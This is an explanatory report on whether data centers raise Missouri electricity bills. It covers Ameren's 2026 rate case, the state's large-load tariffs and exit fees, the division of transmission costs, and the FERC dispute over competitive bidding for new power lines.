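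A utility's profit depends on the size of its rate base, so it has a reason to build more than it needs. Busch, a member of the Public Service Commission's staff, said in 2025 testimony reported by KBIA that "electric utilities profit from putting steel in the ground." He also warned that a single large customer could require more than $1 billion of infrastructure, and that without a new policy other customers would typically share the cost. At the ratio in the table, $1 billion of construction would add about $110 million to the first year's charge.

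### Dividing regional lines among utilities

When a line serves several states, the grid operator divides its yearly cost among utilities, and state regulators then divide each utility's share among its customers. MISO spreads the cost of its two long-range portfolios across its Midwest states in proportion to the energy each area uses. SPP generally spreads the cost of lines at 300 kilovolts or more across its whole region according to peak demand. For lines between 100 and 300 kilovolts, it charges two-thirds of the cost to the local area.

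A utility that gains data centers pays a larger share of the cost of new regional lines. Whether its existing customers pay more depends on how the state divides that share among customers. Suppose a region uses 100 million MWh a year, and its utilities split the $100 million annual cost of new lines according to how much electricity their customers use. A utility whose customers use 10 million MWh pays $10 million. If new data centers add another 10 million MWh, that utility accounts for 20 of the region's 110 million MWh, and its share rises to about $18.2 million.

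If the state also divides the bill by energy use, the original customers pay half of it, $9.1 million, and save money. If the state divides it by peak demand, the original customers could pay more than before, because data centers have higher load factors. With load factors of 50% for the original customers and 80% for the data centers, the original customers would pay about 62% of the bill, or $11.2 million.

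FERC's June 2026 orders on large customers don't settle how costs are divided among retail customers. Marke, the state consumer advocate's economist, quoted FERC's explanation that it was guarding against cost shifting among transmission customers and leaving the states to prevent it among retail customers. Missouri does this in rate cases, where the commission reviews Ameren's revenue and expenses from MISO transmission, among other items.

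### The rate case

Ameren filed its current request for new rates on June 26, 2026. The Missouri Public Service Commission's *Order Suspending Tariff, Giving Notice of Contested Case Status, and Delegating Authority* (2026) put those rates on hold on July 8. An 11-month investigation follows, according to KBIA's *Ameren Missouri customers’ bills could go up by $13 a month* (2026). Ameren expects a decision by May 2027 and new rates in June.

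The commission starts with a test year, 12 months of actual costs and sales that stand in for a normal year. Ameren proposed the year ending March 31, 2026, with many items updated through December 31. The update would capture the $2.3 billion of property Ameren expected to add between those dates. Ameren would have to wait until its next rate case to include a plant that opens in January 2027, and it has usually filed a case about every two years.

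Fuel and purchased power costs can affect bills sooner. Ameren subtracts its income from selling power to others from these costs. Between rate cases, it passes 95% of any change in the net cost on to customers through a separate charge.

The commission can also refuse to let a utility recover what it spent. In 1985, because of mismanagement and overruns, it excluded about $384 million of the Callaway nuclear plant's cost from the rate base of Union Electric, Ameren Missouri's legal name. Marke put that at roughly $1.24 billion in today's money. The commission still found that Callaway justified a 45% rate increase, so customers paid for most of the plant.

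### Dividing the cost among customers

Regulators then divide the total among classes of customer, such as households, small businesses and large factories. The utility prepares a cost-of-service study, which assigns each cost to the customers who cause it, mostly according to their peak demand and energy use. The study also accounts for the voltage at which customers connect. A data center that connects directly to transmission lines doesn't use the wires on neighborhood poles, so the study wouldn't assign it any of the cost of those wires.

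The study is only a starting point, as Ameren's request shows. The table compares the results of Ameren's study, from Wills's testimony, with the increases proposed in Ameren Missouri's *Counsel Filing Letter with Minimum Filing Requirements* (2026).

| Class | Change under the cost study, in millions | Increase Ameren proposed, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| Households | $317.7 | $171.2 |
| Small general service | $19.0 | $40.4 |
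| Large general service | $6.1 | $70.4 |
| Small primary service | –$8.3 | $29.2 |
| Large primary service | –$10.0 | $26.6 |
| Lighting | $18.4 | $5.0 |
| Total | $342.9 | $342.8 |

Under the study, the average household would pay about $24 more a month. Ameren instead proposed to raise every class's rates by 10% to 11%, or $13 a month for households. The 70 customers in the large primary class would have received a rate cut under the study, but would pay an average of $380,000 more a year under the proposal.

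The choice between these two divisions makes a difference of $146 million a year to households, far more than any effect of data centers in this case. Large industrial customers have a reason to argue for the study's results, and a group representing them has joined the case.

### A worked example

A simplified example shows how a data center changes what households pay for transmission. Existing lines cost $400 million a year, and customers share the cost according to their demand at the system's peak. Households account for 4,000 MW of the 8,000 MW peak, so they pay half, or $200 million. When a data center adds 1,000 MW to the peak, the households' share falls to 44.4%.

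| Situation | Yearly cost of lines | Peak demand | Households pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $400 million | 8,000 MW | $200 million |
| It joins, with no upgrades | $400 million | 9,000 MW | $178 million |
| It joins, with $50 million of upgrades | $450 million | 9,000 MW | $200 million |
| It joins, with $120 million of upgrades | $520 million | 9,000 MW | $231 million |
| It closes after the $50 million of upgrades | $450 million | 8,000 MW | $225 million |
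| It closes after the $120 million of upgrades | $520 million | 8,000 MW | $260 million |

Households pay less if the upgrades add less than $50 million a year. If the upgrades add $120 million, households pay about $31 million more, or about $31 a year each when spread over a million households.

These upgrade costs are yearly charges rather than construction prices. At the first-year ratio in the earlier table, $50 million a year would pay for about $450 million of new lines, and $120 million a year would pay for a little over $1 billion. In the example, other customers' demand stays the same, and power plants, which cost more, are left out.

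The amount households pay also depends heavily on the assumption that everyone shares the cost of the upgrades. If regulators charged the data center the full $120 million and still had it pay its share of the old lines, households would pay only $178 million.

The calculation also assumes that the data center draws its full 1,000 MW at the peak. If it cut its demand to 500 MW then, it would also pay a smaller share of the cost of existing lines, and households would break even if upgrades cost $25 million instead of $50 million. Cutting demand at the peak therefore helps households only if it also avoids enough construction.

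A data center that lowers household bills while it is open can raise them after it closes. With $40 million of upgrades, households would save $4.4 million a year while the data center ran. If it shut down, they would pay $20 million a year more than before it arrived, so one year of higher bills would cancel four and a half years of savings. The loss would be smaller if another customer took over the capacity, or if the data center had to pay a large enough exit fee, as Missouri's contracts for large customers aim to ensure.

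Ameren has already lost one very large customer, the Noranda aluminum smelter in southeast Missouri. In 2010 the smelter provided 6% of Ameren's retail revenue, and Ameren asked regulators to make it pay its full costs whether or not it used the power. Noranda later became insolvent and, according to Marke, Ameren's remaining customers had to cover the fixed costs. Data centers would be a much larger share of Ameren's business, since its signed contracts would raise its total sales 60% from 2025 to the end of 2029.

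### Why Ameren wants higher rates now

Ameren's request would raise its yearly revenue by $342.9 million, or 10.4%. *Direct Testimony of Robert B. Dixon* (Dixon, 2026) names infrastructure spending as the largest cause of the increase. Besides the storm repairs and new plants described earlier, this spending includes more than 2,150 devices that detect and isolate outages, and improvements to the Labadie coal plant. In its filing letter, Ameren also cites the higher cost of raising money.

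Ameren's rate request would have been about 50% larger if the company hadn't taken steps to reduce it. It gave customers certain tax credits sooner, phased in higher pension costs and asked for a profit at the bottom of the range its expert considered reasonable. The first two steps mostly change when customers pay, so customers could pay back part of the saving through higher rates later.

This increase would follow one of about $14 a month in 2025 (Schleis, 2026, *Ameren asks to raise prices for upgraded infrastructure, new power plants*). Ameren Missouri points out that its residential rates are still about 27% below the Midwest average. It has also proposed a discount that would cancel out the increase for its poorest customers.

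Dixon testified that data centers "are not driving this request," and the timing supports him. When Ameren filed, it was not yet serving any of the large data centers it had signed as customers. The request includes three new solar plants, but the commission approved them in March 2024, almost a year before Ameren told regulators how data centers would change its need for power.

In October 2026, Wheaton reported that data centers played a larger role in rising rates across Kansas and Missouri, part of a region that has historically had the country's cheapest energy. That report covers two states and several utilities, so it doesn't contradict Ameren's account of one request.

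### The case that data centers lower bills

Many of a utility's costs, such as payments on old power plants, don't change when a customer joins. Ameren (2026) argues that data centers will spread these costs over more customers. The clearest example is Rush Island, a coal plant that closed in October 2024. Customers have to pay off $476 million of its costs, or $673 million with interest. Wills estimates that large customers with signed contracts will cover $206 million of this over time. A new data center did not cause these costs, so each dollar it pays toward them saves other customers a dollar, provided it uses as much power as Ameren expects.

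Wills also compared the costs that large customers add to the current request with what they will pay. Their projects and six employees add $2.8 million a year. Ameren counts $13.4 million of revenue against that, with $10.1 million from the minimum bills in their contracts and $3.3 million from a renewable energy program. Ameren bases its claim that data centers will save customers $21 million over two years on the $10.6 million difference. Each household would save about $4.70 a year.

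That comparison measures incremental cost, which is the cost that would not exist without the new customers. An embedded-cost study assigns each customer class a share of the cost of everything the utility has already built. Wills reported that large customers would also cover their embedded cost, paying 6.8 cents per kilowatt-hour against a cost of 5.4 cents. Because no data center was running in the test year, he based the cost on existing industrial customers that also connect to transmission lines. Data centers should use power more steadily than those customers, which would lower their cost per kilowatt-hour.

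Wills expects large customers to pay $67 per MWh in the first year of the new rates and cost $51 to serve, leaving a margin of $16. But he used market prices for the power they will need, because the plants Ameren is building for them won't enter rates until at least the next case. If those plants cost $2.1 million per megawatt, as Evergy's approved gas plants do, and last 40 years, the capital charge alone would be roughly $33 per MWh in the first year for a data center with an 85% load factor. That would leave $34 for fuel, operating costs, reserve capacity and transmission. Part of the $67 is also a temporary charge that ends when Ameren has enough capacity of its own.

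The margin could therefore disappear when the new plants open, unless regulators raise the rates for large customers. Regulators can do so in any rate case, so today's rates don't determine who will pay for those plants.

Households could also pay more for a while even if data centers cover the costs they cause. Wills expects the fuel charge that all customers pay to rise from 2028, as Ameren buys power for data centers or has less to sell elsewhere. He argues that this is not a subsidy, because data centers will pay more than they cost overall. But Ameren keeps the extra revenue between rate cases, except for any that a sharing agreement returns to customers.

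Forecasts of the longer-term effect differ. In the 2025 case over Ameren's rates for large customers, the commission's staff produced a model in which adding large customers harmed existing ones. *Surrebuttal Testimony of Steven M. Wills* responds that the staff left out tax benefits, overstated the cost of running future plants and assumed that rates would grow by only 2% a year. If rates grow faster, data centers will bring in more money, which helps Ameren's argument, but households will probably pay higher rates too.

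In March, Ameren (2026) cited *US Retail Electricity Rate Trends Analysis*, a national study by the consulting firm Charles River Associates. The study concluded that data centers help spread costs more widely when protections are in place. Those protections are the main point of dispute in Missouri. A national study also can't show whether Ameren's rates will cover the cost of its new plants. In October, Neuman (2026) reported in *AI data centers* that it is difficult to determine how much households benefit from data centers and how much they pay for that benefit.

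### Marke's case that households are exposed

Marke told Schleis that transmission "largely gets glossed over" even though customers ultimately pay for it. He expects households to be more exposed to that cost if regulators don't divide it properly.

Wills responds that large customers' rates already include money for transmission. In the 2025 case, he estimated that 2 GW of large customers would pay enough to cover at least $800 million of new transmission projects. Ameren has since signed contracts for 2.8 GW. If the projects cost more than these customers pay, Ameren says it will propose charging them the difference.

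This answer is reasonable for a line that a utility builds for one data center. It is weaker for regional lines, because the plans don't separate out the costs data centers caused. Money spent on new lines also can't reduce what households pay for old ones. If the upgrades took all the money data centers paid for transmission, households would save nothing on that part of the bill.

Marke noted that Ameren plans to increase its rate base, which includes power plants, by about 90%, compared with the 60% growth in sales. If both happened over the same period, Ameren would have about 19% more invested for each unit of electricity it sold. Ameren is also replacing old equipment and repairing storm damage, so Marke goes too far in attributing the entire increase to a handful of very large customers. Still, the comparison shows that higher sales alone may not be enough to keep rates down.

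He also found that the cost of new power plants had risen by about 79% in a couple of years, which he blamed on data center demand. His figures compare different projects, so they can't show how much of the increase data centers caused. But if he is even partly right, data centers could raise household bills without a subsidy, because Ameren would pay more for the plants it needs to serve everyone else.

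In February 2026, an Ameren manager told St. Louis aldermen that data centers pay to connect to the grid, but that all customers pay for new power plants through rate increases. Ameren later signed the White House pledge that data centers will pay for their own power supply. Marke wants the company to make the same commitment before the commission. He supports Ameren's latest solar and battery projects only if large customers cover the whole cost, and has asked the commission not to let Ameren recover that cost from other customers if the data centers never arrive.

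Marke, Google and the commission's staff all filed new testimony in the rate case on December 4, 2026, according to the Missouri Public Service Commission's *Docket Sheet ER-2026-0291* (2026). Amazon has also joined the case, so two of the companies whose bills are in dispute can argue over how the commission divides the cost.

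## Do Missouri's rules make data centers pay their own costs?

Missouri's rules require large data centers to pay for their own grid connections and for at least 80% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use far less. The rules don't guarantee that data centers will cover the cost of the shared lines and power plants that utilities build because of them. The Public Service Commission will divide those costs among customers in future rate cases.

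### What the state law requires

Senate Bill 4, which Governor Mike Kehoe signed in April 2025, requires each regulated electric company to have separate rates and terms for its largest customers. For companies with more than 250,000 customers, which include Ameren and both Evergy companies, the law applies to customers with a yearly peak demand of 100 MW or more. For smaller companies such as Liberty, the cutoff is 50 MW. Liberty's case was still open for comment when the Missouri Public Service Commission published its *Large Load Tariff Fact Sheet* in April 2026. The law doesn't cover city utilities or cooperatives, so it may not apply to the Nebius campus in Independence.

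The Missouri Public Service Commission's *Report and Order* (2025) approved Evergy's terms. As the order summarizes the law, large customers' rates should reflect their "representative share" of the cost of serving them, and other customers' rates should not include any "unjust or unreasonable costs" from serving those large customers.

People can disagree about what a representative share is. Suppose a utility's existing plants supply 30 million MWh a year at $50 per MWh. Data centers then need another 10 million MWh a year, which new plants supply at $80 per MWh. If everyone pays the new average of $57.50, existing customers pay $225 million more a year. If the data centers pay $80, existing customers pay nothing extra. A utility could call either price a representative share. Wills, Ameren's regulatory director, favors the second reading, and told the commission that the law's purpose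 is to keep large customers from raising anyone else's rates.

Senate Bill 4 also lets utilities charge customers for a new gas plant during construction, an approach called construction work in progress. Paying early reduces the interest that builds up before the plant opens, but households may start paying before the data center that needs the plant has arrived. The Consumers Council of Missouri, an advocacy group, warned in its *Summary of Final Decision* on Ameren's previous rate case that the law created many new ways for electric rates to rise. The group also blamed part of the rate increase in that case on plant-in-service accounting, which lets a utility set aside some of the costs of equipment it adds between rate cases and collect them later.

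### The terms Ameren and Evergy set

In November 2025, the commission approved both companies' large-load tariffs, which are the published prices and contract terms for very large customers. Ameren's took effect on January 4, 2026, and Evergy's on March 9. The terms below come from the commission's Evergy order and the tariff sheets that Ameren Missouri (2025) filed in December.

| Term | Ameren | Evergy |
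|---|---|---|
| Who must use the tariff | New customers or expansions of 75 MW or more | Same |
| Contract length | 12 years, plus up to 5 years to build up demand | Same |
| Minimum bill | Demand charge on 80% of reserved capacity, plus smaller charges | Same, plus a separate grid charge |
| Collateral | Two years of minimum bills, less 25% to 60% for financially strong customers | Same |
| Notice to leave early | 24 months | 36 months |
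| Exit fee after the build-up period | Minimum bills for the rest of the contract, up to 5 years | Minimum bills for the rest of the contract, and at least 1 year |
| Grid connection | Customer pays, except for "network upgrades" | Same |

Evergy and Ameren both use a lower size threshold than the law requires. Evergy had proposed 100 MW. The Sierra Club pushed for a lower figure and, in *Missouri Regulators Approve Consumer Protection Plan for Evergy Customers* (2025), took credit for the change. A 60 MW data center still falls below the threshold. Ameren can count several smaller sites with the same owner as one, which makes it harder for a developer to avoid the tariff by splitting up a project.

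Ameren also requires anyone seeking more than 25 MW to put down a refundable $200,000 deposit toward the cost of studying the project, and more if the studies cost more. The deposit is tiny next to the cost of a data center, so it will discourage only the least serious developers.

If Ameren doesn't yet have enough power plants to serve a new customer, it can buy capacity from others, and the customer pays the full cost on top of its normal rates. Evergy Missouri West filed a similar provision in July 2026 in its *Large Load Power Service* (2026).

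### Reserving 500 megawatts and using 100

Suppose a data center reserves 500 MW from Ameren, finishes its build-up period, and then draws a steady 100 MW because its owner has bought fewer chips than planned. Its bill consists mainly of a demand charge for capacity and an energy charge for the electricity it uses.

Ameren's standard demand charge is $22.43 per kilowatt per month from June through September and $10.66 in the other eight months, which adds up to $175 per kilowatt a year. The tariff sets the minimum at 80% of 500 MW, so the data center pays for 400 MW, or $70 million a year. Energy costs about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. The table leaves out taxes and several small charges.

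| Yearly bill | Uses all 500 MW | Uses 100 MW | Uses 100 MW, if there were no minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand charge | $87.5 million | $70.0 million | $17.5 million |
| Energy charge | $167.6 million | $33.5 million | $33.5 million |
| Total | $255.1 million | $103.5 million | $51.0 million |

The minimum brings in $52.5 million a year that Ameren would otherwise lose. But it applies only to the demand charge, so a data center that uses a fifth of the power it reserved pays about 41% of the full bill rather than 80%.

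Much of the missing energy revenue isn't a loss, because Ameren can burn less fuel or sell the power to someone else. It is harder to recover the cost of a power plant built for a customer that barely uses it. Evergy's approved gas plants cost $2.1 million per megawatt, and at that price a 500 MW plant would cost $1.05 billion. Assuming a 40-year life and the return and taxes in Ameren's current request, customers would owe about $123 million in the plant's first year, before fuel. The data center's minimum demand charge would cover $70 million of that, even if none of the charge went to transmission or older plants.

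Ameren could try to make up the other $53 million by selling the unused power and capacity. If those sales fell short, the commission would have to decide in a later rate case whether to raise the data center's rates, charge other customers or make shareholders absorb the loss. The contract doesn't lock in today's price, so the commission could raise the demand charge.

With two years' notice, the data center can also give up 20% of its reserved capacity for free. That would cut its reservation to 400 MW and its minimum demand charge to $56 million.

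### When a data center leaves

If the same data center kept its full reservation and left with at least five years remaining on its contract, it would owe Ameren an exit fee of $350 million, equal to five years of minimum bills. It would also owe its regular bills during the two-year notice period. For each month of notice it failed to give, it would owe two more months of minimum bills. Ameren must try to resell the capacity, and it refunds what it earns to the customer, up to the amount of the fee.

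Evergy's exit fee can be much larger because it has no five-year cap. A customer with ten years left would owe ten years of minimum bills.

An exit fee helps only if the customer can pay it. This data center would have to post two years of minimum bills as collateral, or $140 million, which is $210 million less than the exit fee. If the owner went bankrupt, Ameren would have to seek the rest alongside other creditors. A customer with a credit rating of at least A- and plenty of cash can post 60% less, or $56 million. Such a company is less likely to fail, and Ameren can demand more collateral if its rating drops.

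The contract is also much shorter than the life of a power plant. After 12 years, customers would have paid off only about 30% of the $1.05 billion plant, leaving $735 million. A data center that gave three years' notice and left when its contract ended would owe no exit fee. Another customer might need the plant by then, especially if demand keeps growing. If not, Ameren's remaining customers could be paying off the balance for another 28 years.

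### Costs that stay in shared rates

The tariffs' strictest rules cover equipment that serves one customer. A data center pays for its own substation and the line that connects it to the grid, and Ameren won't start construction until the customer has paid or arranged to pay in installments. If the new load would overheat a line 30 miles away that also serves a town, the work to prevent that could count as a network upgrade, an improvement to the shared transmission system under MISO's or SPP's rules. The tariffs don't require the customer to pay for network upgrades up front.

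This exception is easy to miss in public descriptions of the rules. KQ2's television report *Missouri leaders tout state's data center consumer protections* (2026) listed full hookup and infrastructure costs among those customers must pay up front. Ameren Missouri (2025) was more precise when it announced the approval of its plan, promising that customers would pay "100% of direct interconnection costs".

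| Cost | How a large customer pays under the tariffs |
|---|---|
| Its own substation and connecting line | Directly |
| Temporary capacity purchases | Directly |
| Upgrades to the shared transmission system | Through its regular rates |
| Large regional lines | Through its regular rates |
| New power plants | Mostly through its regular rates |

Data centers help pay for everything in this table. For the last three rows, though, how much they pay depends on how the commission sets rates, and other customers may have to cover any shortfall. Ameren has promised to propose charging large customers for any transmission shortfall, but the commission doesn't have to approve that proposal.

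Regulators elsewhere have gone further. They ordered Dominion, which serves northern Virginia's large cluster of data centers, to assign some transmission costs directly to data centers, Utility Dive reported. In the earlier example, charging the data center for all $120 million of upgrades cut households' transmission costs by $53 million a year. Deciding which upgrades a data center caused is hard, since a new line may also replace an old one or serve a growing town.

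Missouri's tariffs also have a "cost stabilization rider," which keeps households from covering discounts given to large customers but can't correct base rates that are too low. The commission's fact sheet says the rider ensures the utility can recover all the costs of serving large customers, but the rider in Ameren's tariff is narrower. It applies to customers that qualify for an economic development discount, and it adds a charge if the discount would bring their bill below the normal base rates. If the normal bill is $100 million and the discount is $10 million, the rider adds back the $10 million. If serving the customer actually costs $110 million, the rider doesn't recover the other $10 million.

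### What the commission turned down

The commission's staff thought Evergy's plan needed stronger protections. Evergy had reached a settlement with Google, other large customers, a data center trade group, Ameren and two environmental groups. The staff objected to parts of it and offered an alternative with more detailed prices, to tie each large customer's bill more closely to the cost of serving it. The commission rejected that proposal as too complex and out of line with other states' rules. It also worried that the proposal would drive data centers away.

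The staff also proposed capping large customers at 33% of Evergy's Missouri load. The commission called the figure arbitrary and refused to set a cap. A cap would have reduced the risk of depending on a few companies, but it could have forced Evergy to turn away customers willing to cover their own costs. Ameren's forecast implies that large customers will use more than a third of its electricity by the end of 2029.

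Another dispute concerned Evergy's fuel charge, which all customers pay. When a data center arrives between rate cases, it pays Evergy for its energy, but the cost of the extra wholesale power Evergy buys goes into that charge. The Office of the Public Counsel wanted separate fuel charges for large customers and everyone else. The commission replied that it could change the fuel charge only in a general rate case.

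The staff also wanted Evergy to set aside revenue from new data centers between rate cases and eventually return it to customers. The commission found this one-sided because Evergy would have had to absorb any increase in costs. It also considered the request premature, since Evergy had no customers on the new tariff yet.

Ameren's settlement, which the commission's staff signed, went somewhat further on this point. It returns some excess revenue from large customers to all customers and reserves part of it for low-income households, according to the Missouri Public Service Commission's *PSC Approves Ameren Missouri Large Load Power Rate Plan with Customer Protections* (2025). The commission first said that Ameren would return any large-load revenue above the amount already counted in its rates. Ameren objected that this left out a step, and the Missouri Public Service Commission's *Order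 Nunc Pro Tunc* (2025) replaced the description with a reference to a formula in the settlement.

Ameren's other costs can also rise between rate cases, and Wills explained that the formula takes those increases into account before returning money to customers. If data centers brought in $50 million more than expected but Ameren's other costs rose by $40 million, customers would share in an amount closer to $10 million than $50 million. The commission will decide in a future rate case how quickly to return any money.

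The Missouri Public Service Commission refused to reconsider either approval. It turned down Consumers Council's request in the Ameren case (*Order Denying Application for Rehearing*, 2025) and a request in the Evergy case, where the Public Counsel had objected (*Order Denying Application for Rehearing*, 2026).

### The ratepayer pledge and federal rules

In August, Katie Jereza of the Department of Energy cited President Trump's ratepayer protection pledge. She told Schleis the principle is that "data centers will pay for the infrastructure upgrades for their generation". That clearly covers power plants, but it is less clear whether it covers regional transmission lines, which also serve other customers.

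The pledge is voluntary, so signing it doesn't change anyone's electric rates. Missouri's commission can enforce a tariff or one of its own orders, and a utility can sue over a broken contract. A household whose bill rose because a company ignored the pledge would have no comparable way to get its money back.

FERC, the federal energy regulator, has more power than the pledge gives anyone, but it has left states to protect households. Utility Dive reported that FERC approved rules that Duke, a utility based in North Carolina, proposed for large customers, despite concerns that the rules would shift costs to others.

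SPP has also worked on ways to connect large customers faster. Under one proposal, a data center could get a quick study and an early connection if it agreed to temporary power cuts when the grid was short of capacity. That could delay or avoid some grid upgrades, which would help households no matter how regulators divided the cost.

### Which claims remain untested

State officials and utilities present the rules as a success. Rich Germinder, a senior policy adviser at the Public Service Commission, told KQ2 that Missouri was one of the first states to require tariffs like these. James O'Mara, an economic development manager at Ameren, said large customers must sign contracts before they connect and "have to pay that cost."

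Supporters of Missouri's tariffs have a good case on abandoned projects. A developer that signs a contract and then uses little power will owe tens of millions of dollars a year, which makes speculative projects far riskier for their owners. Before these tariffs, other customers had much less protection from the costs of such projects.

The evidence that large customers will pay all their costs is weaker. The commission found that Evergy's settlement "ensures" they will pay their share, but it based this finding on testimony from an Evergy witness. The finding was also a prediction, because no customer had yet taken service under the tariff.

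Ameren's current rate case will be only a limited test of these rules. In its request, Ameren counts $10.1 million a year from data centers' minimum bills. At the prices it assumed, that would pay for about 66 MW of reserved capacity, or 2% of the 2.8 GW under contract. The other contracts have not started or are still in the early stages of building up.

The case includes one small transmission project built for large customers, who did not pay for it up front. Ameren argues that the revenue from these customers more than covers the project's cost. Later cases may include much larger network upgrades and the plants that Ameren is building for data centers. The commission will then have to decide how much of those costs data centers should pay, and whether the $70 million minimum in the example should be higher.

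## Would competitive bidding make new lines cheaper?

Competitive bidding could make some new power lines cheaper, but developers have finished so few bid lines in MISO and SPP that nobody can say by how much. Bidding would also affect only a small part of what Missouri customers pay, because most lines never go out to bid. The Department of Energy found that incumbents, the companies that already deliver power in an area, built 98% of the country's circuit-miles from 2016 to 2024.

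### What the utilities want

On April 6, 2026, nine utility companies calling themselves the Grid Acceleration Coalition (2026) filed a complaint with FERC against MISO and SPP. Members include Ameren, Evergy and Empire District Electric (known to Missouri customers as Liberty), which together account for all four of the state's investor-owned electric companies.

The companies want MISO and SPP to assign some or all new regional lines to utilities instead of taking bids. That would restore a right of first refusal, which lets the local utility build a new line without competing for it, as the Harvard Electricity Law Initiative (2026) pointed out in a filing against the request. The coalition gave FERC two options:

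- Exempt a regional line from bidding if the process would delay service to a new customer or power plant.
- Suspend bidding on all regional lines for five years, until April 2031.

Neither option would take back lines that developers have already won. In its *Answer of the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, Inc* (2026), the grid operator MISO took no side on whether competition is good policy, but warned that the first option could exempt nearly every line in its long-range portfolios, since almost all of them would help some expected plant or customer. Disputes over each exemption could also use up the time saved. MISO thought a suspension would be easier to run.

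Legislators from five states wrote to FERC to oppose the request. The two from Missouri were State Senator Tracy McCreery, a Democrat, who feared "no regard for cost" without competition, and Representative Ben Keathley, a Republican, who raised similar concerns, according to *Missouri lawmakers fight utility bid to bypass competition on new power lines* (Schleis, 2026). Consumer advocates from several states, including the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, filed a joint objection. In the opinion article *Competitive transmission delivers benefits for the AI economy and customers*, law professor Rossi (2026) urged FERC to keep competition as the default. In *Speed to power requires more transmission, not less competition*, Hazelip (2026) argued that the request would itself cause uncertainty and delay. Hazelip works for National Grid Ventures, a transmission developer with a stake in the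 outcome.

The utilities asked FERC to rule by July 16. FERC missed that date, and Schleis reported the following week that a decision was likely in the fall. FERC probably had not suspended bidding in SPP by November 24, when Cicio (2026) was still accusing SPP, in *FERC must take action to protect ratepayers from higher transmission costs*, of misusing a bidding exemption to favor incumbents. Cicio chairs the Electricity Transmission Competition Coalition, which campaigns against the utilities' request.

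### How bidding began, and where Missouri stands

Before 2011, federal rules generally gave the local utility the first chance to build a regional line, called a right of first refusal. FERC's Order 1000 ended that right because it discriminated against other developers and gave them little incentive to suggest better or cheaper projects, which they could not build. Customers might therefore pay for worse projects. In 2016, federal appeals courts upheld the change in both MISO and SPP, and one court compared a region with such rights to a cartel.

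Order 1000 did not override state laws, so utilities asked legislatures to restore the protection they had lost. Utility Dive reported during a later dispute in Illinois that six states in MISO's territory had refusal laws. E&E News' *Utilities ask FERC to halt transmission competition across Midwest, Plains* reported that Iowa's Supreme Court had overturned another such law and that a federal court had ruled against one in Texas. The US Justice Department has also warned Iowa that such restrictions could raise prices and lower the quality of service.

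Ameren and Evergy have both lost fights over right-of-first-refusal laws in neighboring states. Illinois's governor vetoed one in 2023. E&E News' *Illinois utility tries legal power play to thwart competition* reports that Ameren Illinois then claimed nearly $2 billion of lines that MISO had already opened to bidding, citing a doctrine from old cases about services such as water and sewers. Kansas's legislature has twice rejected a refusal law that Evergy wanted, two Kansas legislators wrote in a letter quoted in the Lawrence Journal-World's *State legislators push back against federal energy regulators ending competitive bids*.

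Missouri appears to have no right-of-first-refusal law. SPP took bids for the Wolf Creek–Blackberry line between Kansas and Missouri, and such a law would normally have kept the Missouri part out of the bidding. Cicio's coalition also said, in a release published by WisBusiness, that all the complaining utilities had lost battles in their home states. If Missouri has no such law, FERC's decision will matter more there than in states that already protect the local utility.

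### Which lines go out to bid

MISO takes bids only on projects that mainly relieve congestion and on projects that serve several purposes across the region, such as the lines in its two long-range portfolios. Even among these, it exempts from bidding upgrades to existing lines, lines in states with right-of-first-refusal laws, and some reliability projects needed within three years. It takes no bids on local projects, lines that connect power plants, or the joint projects with SPP.

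SPP takes bids on a wider range of lines, generally those of at least 100 kilovolts that aren't local. It also exempts urgent reliability projects and lines covered by state right-of-first-refusal laws.

Each of MISO's annual plans contains hundreds of projects, but MISO has opened only 14 to bidding in 11 years, half of them from the 2024 portfolio. Two projects from the 2022 portfolio mostly involved hanging new wires on replacement towers, and each drew only one bid. MISO decided that bidding out such projects wasted time and money, and got permission to stop. Most reconductoring would therefore go to the incumbent whatever FERC decides.

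The 98% figure is a good guide to how little competition there has been, but it doesn't measure bidding directly. An incumbent can win a competitive bid for a line in its own territory, and that line would still count toward the 98%. The figure also covers only finished lines. Because regional lines in MISO take six to ten years, the figure leaves out nearly everything MISO has put out to bid since 2022.

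### Did the winning bids hold?

Geoff Marke, the state consumer advocate's economist, told Schleis that bidding would "force everybody to be more professional and curb those costs." A developer trying to underbid a rival has more reason to cut costs than a utility whose profit grows with its spending. The utilities reply that regulators already review their costs and can refuse to let them recover wasteful spending.

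The best-known estimate of the savings comes from the Brattle Group's 2019 report for LS Power, a developer that competes to build lines. Brattle compared winning bids for 16 projects with the grid operator's first estimate or, in some regions, the lowest bid from an incumbent, and estimated that competition could save 20% to 30%. But developers had not yet built most of these projects, and only three were in MISO or SPP.

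The coalition cites later work that used final costs instead. In 2023, an industry group called Developers Advocating Transmission Advancements (DATA) found that outside developers' final costs exceeded their winning bids by 59% to 66% on average. Bids often cap costs, but the caps have exceptions for things like inflation and material prices. Final costs were also about 6% above the estimates Brattle had used for comparison, or 12% after DATA corrected for a change in one project's scope.

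For a winning bid of $100 million, those averages imply a first estimate of just over $150 million and a final cost of $159 million to $166 million. The bid is about a third below the first estimate, but the finished line costs more than that estimate. Cicio's coalition reports an average saving of 34% across 19 bid projects. That would be strong evidence if it came from final costs, but comparing only bids with first estimates in the utilities' own data would give about the same figure.

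An overrun doesn't prove bidding failed, though, because the incumbent might have gone over its estimate too. Brattle found that incumbents' costs typically rose 18% to 70%. The consulting firm Concentric objected that Brattle had used a small sample and very early estimates. Concentric's own 2019 report, which the transmission trade group WIRES hosts on its website, put the change between –2.9% and 7%. The table combines these figures with DATA's.

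| Incumbent's final cost, compared with the first estimate | Effect of bidding if the outside developer finishes 6% above the estimate | Effect if it finishes 12% above |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% below (Concentric, low) | 9% more expensive | 15% more expensive |
| 7% above (Concentric, high) | 1% cheaper | 5% more expensive |
| 18% above (Brattle, low) | 10% cheaper | 5% cheaper |
| 70% above (Brattle, high) | 38% cheaper | 34% cheaper |

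The calculation is rough because the studies cover different projects and define the first estimate differently. It still shows that savings from bidding depend at least as much on how well incumbents control costs as on whether outside developers keep their promises. Both sides have mostly gathered evidence about the bidders, so better data on incumbents would help settle the argument.

The record in MISO and SPP is also better than DATA's averages suggest. Only one line from MISO's bidding process is finished: Duff–Coleman, on the Indiana–Kentucky border. It opened six months early and cost less than the developer, LS Power, had committed to. DATA's sample included two MISO projects and none from SPP, so at most one of the two was running.

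Missouri's own example is the Wolf Creek–Blackberry line. NextEra Energy, which built it, announced in October 2025 that the line had opened ahead of schedule and on budget. This is encouraging, but the claim comes from the builder, and a budget can include increases that the developer negotiated after winning the bid. Finishing on budget also doesn't show what Evergy or another incumbent would have charged for the same line.

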